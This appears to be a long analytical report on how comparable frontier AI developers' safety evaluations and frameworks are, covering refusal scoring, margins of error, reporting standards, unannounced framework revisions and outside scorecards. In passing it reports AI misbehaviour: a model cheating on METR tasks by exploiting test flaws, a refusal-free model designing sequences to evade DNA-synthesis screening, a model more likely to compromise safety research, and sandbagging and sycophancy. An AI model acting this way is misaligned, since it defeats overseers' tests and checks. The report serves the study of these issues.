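Counting the best of several attempts makes sense in hacking, because an attacker can usually see which attempt worked. It makes less sense for advice about a laboratory procedure, because a novice with twelve different answers may not know which one to trust. A consensus score better reflects how much the answers would help that novice.

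### Safeguards and model versions

Refusals can hide an ability completely, as SecureBio found when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. One task asked the model to design genetic sequences that would get past the screening systems of companies that make DNA to order. The version intended for release refused outright, but a version without trained refusals got the highest score SecureBio had recorded on that test.

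The score also depends on how the tester counts refusals. Suppose a model gets 45 of 100 questions right and 45 wrong, and refuses the other 10. It scores 45% if the tester marks refusals as wrong, 50% if the tester leaves them out, and 55% if the tester counts them as right, as OpenAI does when it judges whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Reflection marked refusals on the VCT as wrong. On World-Class Biology, a harder test with written answers, the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives Beam's score with and without refusals. Excluding refusals raised the score from 37.9% to 39.8% and moved Beam from eighth to sixth among 13 models. The second ranking isn't necessarily fairer, because models that refuse different questions are then scored on slightly different sets of questions.

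The model in a report may differ from the released one, as with Grok 4 Fast. SecureBio had access to several checkpoints of Sol, which are copies saved during development, and published results for the one it was told was representative of the launch version. In another assessment, SecureBio ran its question-and-answer tests on the newer of two pre-release checkpoints. Testing early gives a developer time to act on the results, but readers have to trust that later training changed little.

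Safeguard tests are no easier to compare. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on how often attacks get past a model's protections. That work found that differences between systems often reflected how researchers measured success more than how good the attacks were.

### What counts as a correct answer

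Even a formatting problem can lower a score. Reflection's software prompted models to reply with "ANSWER: $LETTERS", where "$LETTERS" stood for the options they had chosen. Some models copied the dollar sign, and the software then treated their answers as missing. Reflection fixed this by removing the sign before marking. A tester who overlooked the problem would have reported lower scores for those models, and readers would have attributed them to a lack of knowledge.

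Cheating is harder to deal with. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. A model may cheat by exploiting a flaw in the test so that it appears to complete a task. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating.

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, a larger difference than most developers could hope to show between one model and the next. Developers could reasonably count cheating as failure, since the model didn't do the work. But a model that cheated might have been able to do the task properly, so a low estimate could understate its ability. If a developer publishes only one of these numbers, readers also don't learn that the model cheated often enough to change the result, which itself matters for safety.

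### How much a small test can show

Two developers could run a test in exactly the same way and still get different scores by chance. In 2025, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. As an illustration, suppose a model scores 60% on a test of that length. If the questions are a random sample of those Anthropic could have asked, the usual approximation for the 95% margin of error gives:

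1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 33) ≈ 0.17

The margin is about 17 percentage points either way, so the model's score on a much longer test of the same kind could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 77%. Reducing the margin to three points would take about 1,000 questions. Few experts could write that many good questions about biological weapons, and a developer would have to keep them all secret.

The same calculation gives a margin of about nine points for Beam's 52% on 107 VCT questions, and about five for o3's 44% on 322. If o1 and o3 both answered all 322 questions, the nine-point gap between them is probably real. The order of the models in Reflection's comparison is much less certain, because only six points separated the top six models on the VCT, where Beam tied for third.

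Reflection ran each test three times and combined the results. This reduces the effect of luck in a model's answers but doesn't add new questions. On another of its biology tests, which covers human pathogens, Beam came first with 61%, ahead of GLM-5.2 with 60.7%. The test has 100 questions, so over three runs Beam's lead was one correct answer out of 300.

Reflection's comparison has an important advantage over scores collected from different reports because Reflection tested Beam and 12 other open models itself, using the same questions, scoring rule and answer-length limit. Using the same questions also makes a gap between models more reliable than their separate margins of error suggest, because a difficult set of questions affects them all. But Reflection chose the conditions, and it could run the tests easily only because anyone can download the rival models. OpenAI could not test a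 version of Claude without safeguards unless Anthropic provided one.

### The STREAM reporting standard

Developers could make many of these problems visible by reporting their tests in more detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for doing so, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". The checklist's first version covers chemistry and biology benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. It wasn't designed for experiments with volunteers or for open-ended attempts to provoke bad behaviour.

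The checklist has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | What a report should include |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The capability and threat the test concerns, the scores that would show a dangerous ability to be present or absent, and a sample question with an answer |
| Construction and scoring | The number and type of questions, how the testers created and checked the marking criteria, and who or what marked the answers |
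| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards that were on, and the methods used to get the best performance |
| Model performance | Typical or maximum scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | How human experts performed and who they were, or another comparison and the reason for using it |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what evidence would have refuted it, predictions about future performance, the time allowed for interpreting results before release, and any notable disagreements |

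Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, so no more than 23 apply to any one test. For example, a report needs to describe human markers only if people marked the answers.

For each criterion, a report earns one point, half a point or nothing. If the developer used only some of a test's questions, the report earns half a point for stating how many. To earn the full point, it must also give the total and explain how the developer chose the questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* does this for the VCT in two sentences, explaining that the developer left out the 172 questions that require images.

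The details have to appear in the report itself, so a developer that omits the expert score gets no credit for citing a paper that includes it. If a detail would be dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent organisation and include that organisation's statement about it in the report.

A high STREAM score doesn't mean that a test was good or that a model is safe. McCaslin and colleagues say that a report could meet the standard even if its tests were badly flawed, as long as it gave readers enough information to notice the flaws.

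### What three reports left out

In October 2025, Reed and colleagues published their assessment of the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against the STREAM standard. They chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available. Two of the three researchers independently assessed most of the tests, but only one made the first assessment of Google's report. All three then met to settle disagreements, and they invited the companies to comment. All three had helped to write STREAM, so this was not an independent trial of the standard.

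They found that 16 of 23 criteria were at least partly met for at least one test in the three reports, and eight of those were fully met for at least one test. These totals overstate how well any single report did, because they combine the best parts of all three. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test of laboratory procedures, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long biology questions. Anthropic's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

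Each developer could have improved its report by including details that another had provided. On the VCT, Google gave margins of error but no expert score, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave an expert score but no margins of error. OpenAI clearly explained that it had changed another test, ProtocolQA, from multiple choice to written answers, but it did not explain how the format it chose for the VCT might affect the results.

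No report met any of the other seven criteria, even partly. None gave a sample question, a full description of elicitation or the specific results that would have changed its conclusion. The missing elicitation details hinder comparison most, because readers need them to account for differences in prompts, harnesses and attempts.

The report said that Anthropic's 33-question test covered biological weapons and steps in making them. Readers couldn't tell from this whether the model had to recall facts or plan a difficult procedure, so they couldn't judge how worrying a high score would be. One sample question, with the dangerous details removed, would have helped.

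All three reports came out before STREAM did, so the results describe developers' habits, not their response to the standard. Reed and colleagues called for similar assessments of later reports, but nobody appears to have published one. Their impression was that reporting had become more detailed over time. The VCT passage in the *Beam Model Technical Report* fits that impression, though it is only one passage from one company. It gives the number of questions, the format, the scoring rule, an expert score and several limitations, and Reflection lists its test settings nearby.

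### Evaluation Cards

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examines reporting on a much larger scale. It covers AI benchmarks in general, including mathematics and programming, and combines results from public leaderboards and developers' own reporting into a database of 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. The abstract and the main text give slightly different totals for the results (101,843 and 101,955) and for the interviews behind the project (10 and 12).

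The team first checked whether another researcher would have the basic settings needed to repeat a test. These include the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, and the maximum length of its output. For tests in which a model carries out a task, the required settings also include the harness. The team grouped the results by model, benchmark and scoring method, which gave 50,461 combinations. At least one required setting was missing from 96.5% of them.

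For 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark, the database had results from both the developer and an outsider. The outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, while the developers' contained none. Some of the missing settings may exist in documents that the database didn't capture, but a reader who finds a score on a leaderboard will rarely find the settings with it.

Most scores also can't be checked against another party's result, because only one party had reported one for 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups of results in which several organisations had reported on the same measure. In 94 of these groups (51.9%), the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold.

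Of all the pairs with results from more than one party, only 7.2% showed a difference above the threshold. The figure of 51.9% applies to a narrower set, in which different organisations had reported on the same measure. The 181 groups are a tiny part of the database, and organisations may be more likely to repeat tests that are popular or disputed, so the study does not show that half of all published scores are unreliable.

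The researchers also applied the same threshold to every test, whatever its length. On a test of 100 questions, two careful teams could easily differ by more than five points through chance alone. Other disagreements probably come from differences in harnesses, answer formats or scoring rules. Almost all the results are reported without basic settings, so a reader who finds two different scores for the same model usually can't tell what caused the difference.

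## Can one developer's reports be compared across years?

Comparing a developer's reports across years avoids some of these problems, because the same company wrote the definitions and ran most of the tests. But companies change their tests, their risk levels and the dangers they cover. OpenAI was reporting on persuasion and biological weapons as early as 2023. In 2025 it stopped grading models for persuasion. It still grades them for biological weapons, but on a different scale.

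### Persuasion

OpenAI's GPT-4 card of March 2023 discussed persuasion mainly as a matter of propaganda. It reported that GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with help from a human editor, but gave no measurements. For the GPT-4o card of August 2024, OpenAI tested whether the model could change people's political opinions, and graded it Medium for text and Low for voice. The two cards don't show whether GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4, because OpenAI relied on testers' opinions for the first and an experiment for the second.

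Readers could follow the grades from one release to the next, but only for a short time. OpenAI published findings under its 2023 framework for six models and products, from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. In April 2025, eight months after the GPT-4o card, it removed persuasion from the framework, a change Fortune reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025).

OpenAI now tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible way for AI to cause the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the ability involved. The harm must be severe, and it must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021. It must also either take effect at once or be impossible to remedy. OpenAI wrote that persuasion does not fit because the framework covers only harms that meet its definition of severe. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide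 solutions, such as laws and technical standards for tracing where AI-generated content came from.

This is reasonable for a model like GPT-4o, whose writing was no more persuasive overall than that of professionals. It is less convincing for the top of the old scale, where a Critical model could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi reports that OpenAI's o3 model called the argument "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended that OpenAI at least keep studying persuasion as a research category. Zvi accepts that work on Medium persuasion belongs elsewhere, but insists that society could not deal with a Critical model and that a company has to track a risk long before it becomes a problem.

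Zvi is right on this point. In the same revision, OpenAI created research categories for abilities that could cause severe harm but don't yet meet all five criteria. It put nuclear weapons and sandbagging in these categories and could have put persuasion there too.

OpenAI promises to publish test results only for the dangers it tracks, so its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 gave no grade for persuasion. Its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 covers "harmful manipulation", but OpenAI set numbered risk tiers only for the other three risks and called its approach to manipulation "exploratory". It expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand, at least for dangers such as influence operations.

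OpenAI also moved persuasion partly into its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. The company reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values, including human agency, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. A rule that a model should let people make their own decisions is useful, but it doesn't show how persuasive the model would be if someone bypassed the rule.

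The persuasion series therefore supports one finding about 2024 but doesn't show how the risk has changed since. A buyer or regulator who sees a Medium grade for persuasion in GPT-4o's card and no grade in a 2026 card can't conclude from this that the danger has gone down.

### Biological weapons

OpenAI's reporting on biology has continued throughout, and its verdicts have become steadily more serious.

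| Date | Model | Selected evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Shortened experts' research, but its answers were often too vague to use | No grade |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | 69% on questions about practical laboratory work | Low |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | Could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats | Medium |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | No definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm | High, as a precaution |
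| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Tests included finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | High |

Only the Low and Medium grades in this table come from the same scale. The 2025 revision removed those grades, so OpenAI would now report both GPT-4o and o1-preview as below High. Similarly, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex are both rated High, which doesn't show how much more capable one is than the other.

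OpenAI also narrowed the category from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in the 2024 grades to only chemical and biological weapons in the current ones. It moved radiological and nuclear weapons to its research categories because much of the knowledge needed for a nuclear weapon is classified, the materials are hard to get, and nobody can study the subject fully outside a classified setting. OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be more severe, so the lack of nuclear grades, like the lack of persuasion grades, is not evidence that the risk is low.

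The Frontier Governance Framework's second and third tiers for these weapons repeat the 2025 definitions of High and Critical almost word for word. Its first tier covers everything from a model no better than a search engine to one that gives experts minor help, a range that roughly spans the difference between GPT-4o and o1-preview. But OpenAI uses a much lower bar for serious harm in this document, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

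The tests changed too. By 2025, OpenAI was testing models on five stages of making a biological threat, from the initial idea to the release of the biological agent. OpenAI also committed to testing with the highest settings and the best supporting software available, and to treating each result as a lower bound on what the model can do. These are good changes, but a higher score in a later report could be partly due to better elicitation.

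Results from a single report are more useful. Suppose one card reports that model A scored 50% on a test and model B scored 60%. The next card uses a harder test, on which B scores 30% and C scores 45%. If both tests measure the same skill, a reader can conclude that B is better than A and C is better than B. But the reader can't add the two gaps and conclude that C is 25 points better than A, because a point on one test isn't equivalent to a point on the other. To measure the whole change from A to C, OpenAI would have to run A on the harder test.

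Even so, the evidence in the table leaves little doubt that OpenAI's models have become more capable in biology.

### The 2025 revision and its planned replacement

OpenAI had broader reasons for revising its framework in 2025. It believed its models had until then been too weak to cause severe harm even without safeguards, but it expected that to change soon, so it wanted the framework to cover safeguards in more detail. It was also releasing models more often, so it needed automated tests that it could run quickly.

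Critics outside the company agreed with some of this. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the new attention to the danger of misaligned models used by OpenAI's own staff, which the old version had addressed in a single sentence on alignment. But the post called the proposed safeguards inadequate.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework again. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* says the reason is that models are approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* says outside organisations are to take part. It is less clear who inside the company will do the work. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had dissolved its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

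No new version of the framework appears to have come out by early December 2026, so nobody outside OpenAI can yet say what it will change. OpenAI has kept using the April 2025 version, which it cited on 1 September when it designated Astra as Critical. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, and rated it Critical, up from High for GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

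For now, this delay makes OpenAI's ratings easier to compare. The company has used the same definitions since April 2025, so its High ratings in cybersecurity from early 2026 and its Critical ratings from the autumn are on the same scale.

OpenAI has changed its practices more than its definitions. Since the attack on Hugging Face, it has introduced much closer monitoring during training, which The Next Web says adds about 20% to computing costs. In November, OpenAI also described a ban on live internet access during frontier training. Two models with the same rating could therefore have had very different protections, depending on when OpenAI trained them.

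### How many changes do developers announce?

When OpenAI revised its safety framework in 2025, it listed twelve changes, including the removal of persuasion, but left others off the list. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures how common such omissions are among the twelve developers that published safety frameworks after the 2024 Seoul summit. It traces 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions. It counts a statement as a commitment whether the company says it "must" follow a practice or only that it "may".

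Zhu counted a change to a commitment as material if it affected at least one of six things: the commitment's scope, what triggers it, who has to act, how strong the obligation is, what the company discloses, or what follows from a result. The next question was whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. Sometimes a company had named the general class of commitment without the direction or substance of the change. Zhu called these changes partially announced, and reported the "silent revision rate" in two ways:

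Strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes = (118 + 134) ÷ 392 ≈ 64%

Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes = 118 ÷ 392 ≈ 30%

These figures come from eight of the twelve pairs. The other four belong to xAI, which published no account of its revisions. The last column below leaves out new commitments and counts a commitment as weakened if the company removed it or moved it to another document.

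| Revision | Words in company's account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Share of changes that weakened a commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 4,710 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 14,274 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI 2023 to 2025 | 1,971 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 863 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 358 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
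| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 1,353 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 291 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver (South Korea) 2024 to 2.0 | 2,139 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

In OpenAI's revision, 30 of the 32 material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. In 2023 the company committed to continue enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models. In 2025 it replaced this commitment with a clause that leaves such testing to its own discretion. The twelve listed changes include neither this replacement nor a new footnote, which says that models OpenAI derives from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no extra safety measures.

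An announcement that only partly describes a change can be misleading. Google DeepMind once defined a threshold for AI research partly as doubling the 2020–2024 pace. It later replaced this with substantial acceleration from "historical rates", which is harder to check, and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

Anthropic wrote more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 of its policy but left two-thirds of the material changes at least partly unexplained. Companies that listed more separate changes tended to have lower rates, though eight pairs are too few to be confident. A redline, which is a marked-up copy that shows every edit, works best. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest. Zhu traced one of those five revisions and found five material changes. The redline showed all of them, but the prose summaries Anthropic published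 with it fully identified only three.

Zhu proposes that developers list every material change to a commitment and whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, so that readers can check the list against the text. A redline would satisfy this, but it doesn't separate important edits from trivial ones, and readers of the one Zhu traced could not tell the direction of two of the five changes. Developers would also have to stop replacing files without a new version number. Zhu found nine such replacements, two of them material, including one that changed the scope of Meta's whole framework.

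### How reliable are Zhu's figures?

Overall, Zhu found that 75% of changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. This excludes 173 new commitments, and counting all of those as strengthenings would lower the share to about 48%. Zhu also counted mixed changes, which made a commitment weaker in one respect and stronger in another, as weakenings. Excluding them lowers the 75% to 70%. There is good evidence that companies loosen old commitments more often than they tighten them, but this does not show that their frameworks are weaker as a whole.

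The study also found that weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings (70% against 52%). Most of this gap comes from changes that companies mentioned only vaguely, which made up 37% of weakenings and 22% of strengthenings. Under the lenient rule, which counts a change as silent only if the company left it out entirely, the figures are 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There were also few strengthenings to compare, with 54 across the eight pairs and only two in OpenAI's revision.

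The study's main weakness is how it classified changes. Zhu, the sole author, wrote the rules and settled the disputed cases. Claude models helped with the first round and did all the independent checks, so no second person tested the judgements. Some of the documents were also by Anthropic, which makes Claude. On a sample of fifty items, two other Claude models agreed closely with Zhu about which changes were material. They agreed much less about which changes the companies had announced, scoring 0.59 and 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.667 is a common minimum for tentative conclusions.

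Most of these disagreements were about whether a change was announced or partially announced. As Zhu corrected the coding, the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. Counting sections instead of individual commitments lowers the strict rate to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

Even with these corrections, the companies' accounts are incomplete. Someone comparing a 2024 report with a 2026 one should read both versions of the framework behind them, because the developer's summary of the changes will probably omit some or describe them vaguely. Zhu did not study model reports. Readers have even less help with those, because developers rarely list what they changed from one report to the next.

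### Comparing a new model report with older ones

Simula, a Norwegian research institute, looked at such changes in July 2026. It compared Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with four of the company's earlier cards, and with cards by OpenAI and Google. It assessed only the documents and did not test the models.

Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* highlights several ways the new model did worse than its predecessors. The UK's AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research, that is, to work against attempts to test it. Protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, had weakened, and the model handled conversations about self-harm less well.

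Anthropic reported all of this in the card, but Simula argues that it did so quietly, under a reassuring headline. Simula found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. A reader who compares only the summaries of successive cards could therefore miss the results that got worse. Simula's summary also omits the starting point of the sevenfold increase. A rise from 0.1% to 0.7% of tests would be much less worrying than one from 10% to 70%.

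Other changes make the scores themselves harder to compare. Anthropic stopped disclosing some details about contamination, which happens when test questions get into a model's training data and inflate its scores. Without those details, readers can't tell whether more contamination explains part of an increase over last year's score. Anthropic still disclosed more about contamination than OpenAI or Google did. Anthropic also added a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. An outsider who tests the public product might get a lower score than the one in the card and not know why.

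Simula found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest results, which depended on internal tools, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to customers. It considers this common across the industry.

A developer can also make progress look steadier by changing the older model it uses for comparison. Zvi accuses Google of doing this in its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. He says Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.1 Pro on producing forbidden content, and with Gemini 3.8 Flash elsewhere.

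Suppose 3.1 Pro flatters users in 20% of tests, 3.8 Flash in 10% and Argon in 15%. Google could truthfully report that Argon improved on 3.1 Pro without disclosing that it did worse than 3.8 Flash. On a measure where 3.8 Flash did worse than 3.1 Pro, Google could compare Argon with 3.8 Flash instead and again report an improvement.

Google's use of two baselines doesn't prove that it chose them to make Argon look better. It may have had results for only one older model on some tests, or considered one a fairer comparison for Argon. Evidence that Google had results for both models and left out the ones that made Argon look worse would prove the charge. Google could settle the question by publishing both models' scores on every measure, or by explaining each time why it used only one.

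## How do outsiders compare developers, and do their results agree?

Outsiders compare developers either by scoring their documents or by running the same tests on their models. A scorecard can cover dozens of subjects, but the scorers mostly have to trust what the companies write. Running the same tests shows how the models behave, but only on the tasks tested.

### Four scorecards

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers the widest range of subjects. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, particularly AI. Its index compares nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. "Existential safety" means how well a company has prepared to control AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

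The institute's staff collected the evidence, mostly from public documents, and added survey answers from five of the companies. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area and then averaged the six areas, so the four indicators on existential safety affect a company's overall score as much as the nine on current harms.

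No company got more than a C+. Anthropic came first with 2.66, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. The index lists OpenAI's grade as a C in its table but a C+ in its text. The C is probably right, since a C+ starts at 2.3. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The experts also criticised the leading companies because none had run a trial with volunteers to measure how much its flagship model would help someone cause harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests.

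*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) addresses the narrower question of how much companies tell the public. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern what went into a model, mainly data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern how people use it and how the company responds. A company earns a point for disclosing something, whether or not it reflects well on the company.

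Two members of the team scored every indicator independently and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions. The companies could then correct mistakes or disclose more, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average. IBM scored highest with 95 points, and the average was about 41. Four of the 13 companies tested their model's risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Only IBM supplied the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat its risk tests.

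In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) of the non-profit SaferAI scored the promises in twelve companies' safety frameworks, using only the text of the frameworks. They gave each framework a score from 0% to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, which were based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework that partly addresses a criterion, with little detail, gets 25% for it, and "we may consider" scores lower than "we will".

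The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best provision in any of the twelve frameworks for each of the 65 criteria. If there were only two criteria, and company A scored 75% and 0% on them while company B scored 0% and 75%, each would average 37.5%, but a third company that copied the better provision on each would score 75%.

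Most companies could improve their frameworks a great deal by adopting provisions that other companies already have. In governance, a framework combining the best existing provisions would score 75%, while the median company scored 20%. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive responsible for risk, and the median company scored 0%. But in risk analysis, the best provisions combined would score only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, so there was no good example to copy.

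*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) studied the documents for five frontier models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, and found 947 different section names. Information on how to use a model appeared under 97 names, evaluation under 52 and training under 38. Someone comparing two documents often can't look for the same fact under the same heading, and a program that collects facts automatically will miss many of them. Most of these documents were ordinary model cards, though, so the 947 names don't show how much the leading developers' reports differ.

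Mamirov and colleagues also built an automatic scoring system that searches the web for each model's documentation and uses votes from three language models to rate each item as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. Safety evaluations and critical risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, made up 45% of the score. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3 in total. The paper contains some inconsistencies, including a scoring scheme described as having 23 subsections when its table lists 36.

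### Comparing the rankings

The table shows the nine companies that appear in at least two of the first three scorecards. The fourth column counts only the ten transparency indicators that deal most directly with a model's risks and built-in protections.

| Developer | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 (A = 4.0) | Wan and colleagues, December 2025 (out of 100) | Risk and protection indicators only (out of 10) | Stelling and colleagues |
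|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 46 | 7 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 35 | 7 | 33% |
| Google | 2.01 | 41 | 3 | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 31 | 1 | 21% |
| Amazon | Not scored | 39 | 5 | 18% |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | 26 | 0 | Not scored |
| xAI | 0.65 | 14 | 0 | 16% |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 32 | 2 | Not scored |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 18 | 1 | Not scored |

One passage in the transparency paper gives Anthropic 43 points and Meta 28, but the published average works out only with 46 and 31.

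Of the five companies in all three scorecards, Anthropic always comes first and xAI always comes last. The Future of Life Institute and Wan and colleagues scored eight companies in common, and their rankings of those companies have a correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. That is fairly close agreement for scorecards that measure different things, but eight companies are too few to support a firm conclusion.

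These two rankings disagree most about DeepSeek, which is seventh of the eight on safety but fourth on transparency. DeepSeek earned much of its transparency score by describing its model and the computing power behind it. It has not published a safety framework, and the institute's experts failed it on risk assessment.

Google also ranks above OpenAI on overall transparency but below it in the safety index. Google leads on transparency because it disclosed more about its training data, access to its model and how it releases models. On the ten risk and protection indicators, OpenAI earned seven points and Google three, which matches the order in the safety index. The transparency total would therefore mislead someone who wants to know which company says more about danger.

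Meta scored one percentage point higher than Google in the SaferAI study. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta committed more explicitly to modelling threats and monitoring models after release, while Google relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". They acknowledge that their scoring involves judgement, so a one-point gap is best treated as a tie. An earlier scorecard by AI Lab Watch, which also considered research and model cards, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%.

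The safety index and the SaferAI study aren't fully independent. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence to grade safety frameworks, though the institute's own experts did the grading. They put Google (C) slightly ahead of Meta (C-). Both scorecards put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, but this agreement is weaker confirmation than if the two teams had gathered their evidence separately.

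SaferAI also discloses a conflict of interest, having helped write the framework of G42, a company that came third with 24%. G42's score may be fair, since people who know the criteria are likely to write a framework that meets them. But in that case the score shows how well G42 followed SaferAI's advice, and is weaker evidence that the advice was good.

The results disagree most about xAI. Wan and colleagues ranked it joint last on transparency, with 14 points, while Mamirov and colleagues put it among the leaders, at about 80%. This is probably partly because they reviewed different documents. Wan and colleagues scored Grok 3 and gave xAI no credit on risks. Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the card for a later model, Grok 4.1. That card concentrates on refusals, resistance to attacks and dual-use risks, which their scheme weights most heavily.

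The scoring standards also differed. Wan and colleagues gave credit for a reproducible test only if the company published code and prompts, while the *AI Transparency Atlas* gave full marks for a detailed description. Wan and colleagues also tried using an AI agent as a research assistant. It often found information that people had missed, but it also returned material that only looked relevant, so experts had to check its findings. In the *Atlas*, language models made that judgement, so its 80% for xAI is the least reliable of these results.

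Some of the differences may be due to timing. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The safety index came out after the change, and one of its experts wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". The experts still gave Anthropic's framework the highest grade, a B-, because they found it the most detailed.

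### Has transparency declined?

The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an article by members of the index team, presents this as a decline in companies' openness, while acknowledging that the criteria had changed. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team made several of the old ones stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for any clear description of its model's capabilities, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for.

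A company that disclosed the same information in both years could therefore have lost points. The selection of companies also changed, and the four that the team scored for the first time all finished in the bottom half. The 17-point fall does not measure how much less companies disclosed.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of the companies its team contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report on their own practices, but only 30% did in 2025. This drop affects the scores, because companies had used their 2024 reports to disclose things they had never published before. Mistral prepared its own report in 2024, but in 2025 the team had to search for the information itself, and Mistral's score fell from 55 to 18. The team also prepared Anthropic's report in 2025, yet Anthropic lost only five points, so the lack of a company report can't explain every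 large fall.

Some companies have also disclosed less than before. AI21 Labs gave figures for computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but withheld them in 2025, though its overall score was among the highest. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. These omissions, like the unannounced changes Zhu found in safety frameworks, are easy to miss without comparing one year's documents with the last.

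### Disclosure, promises and safety

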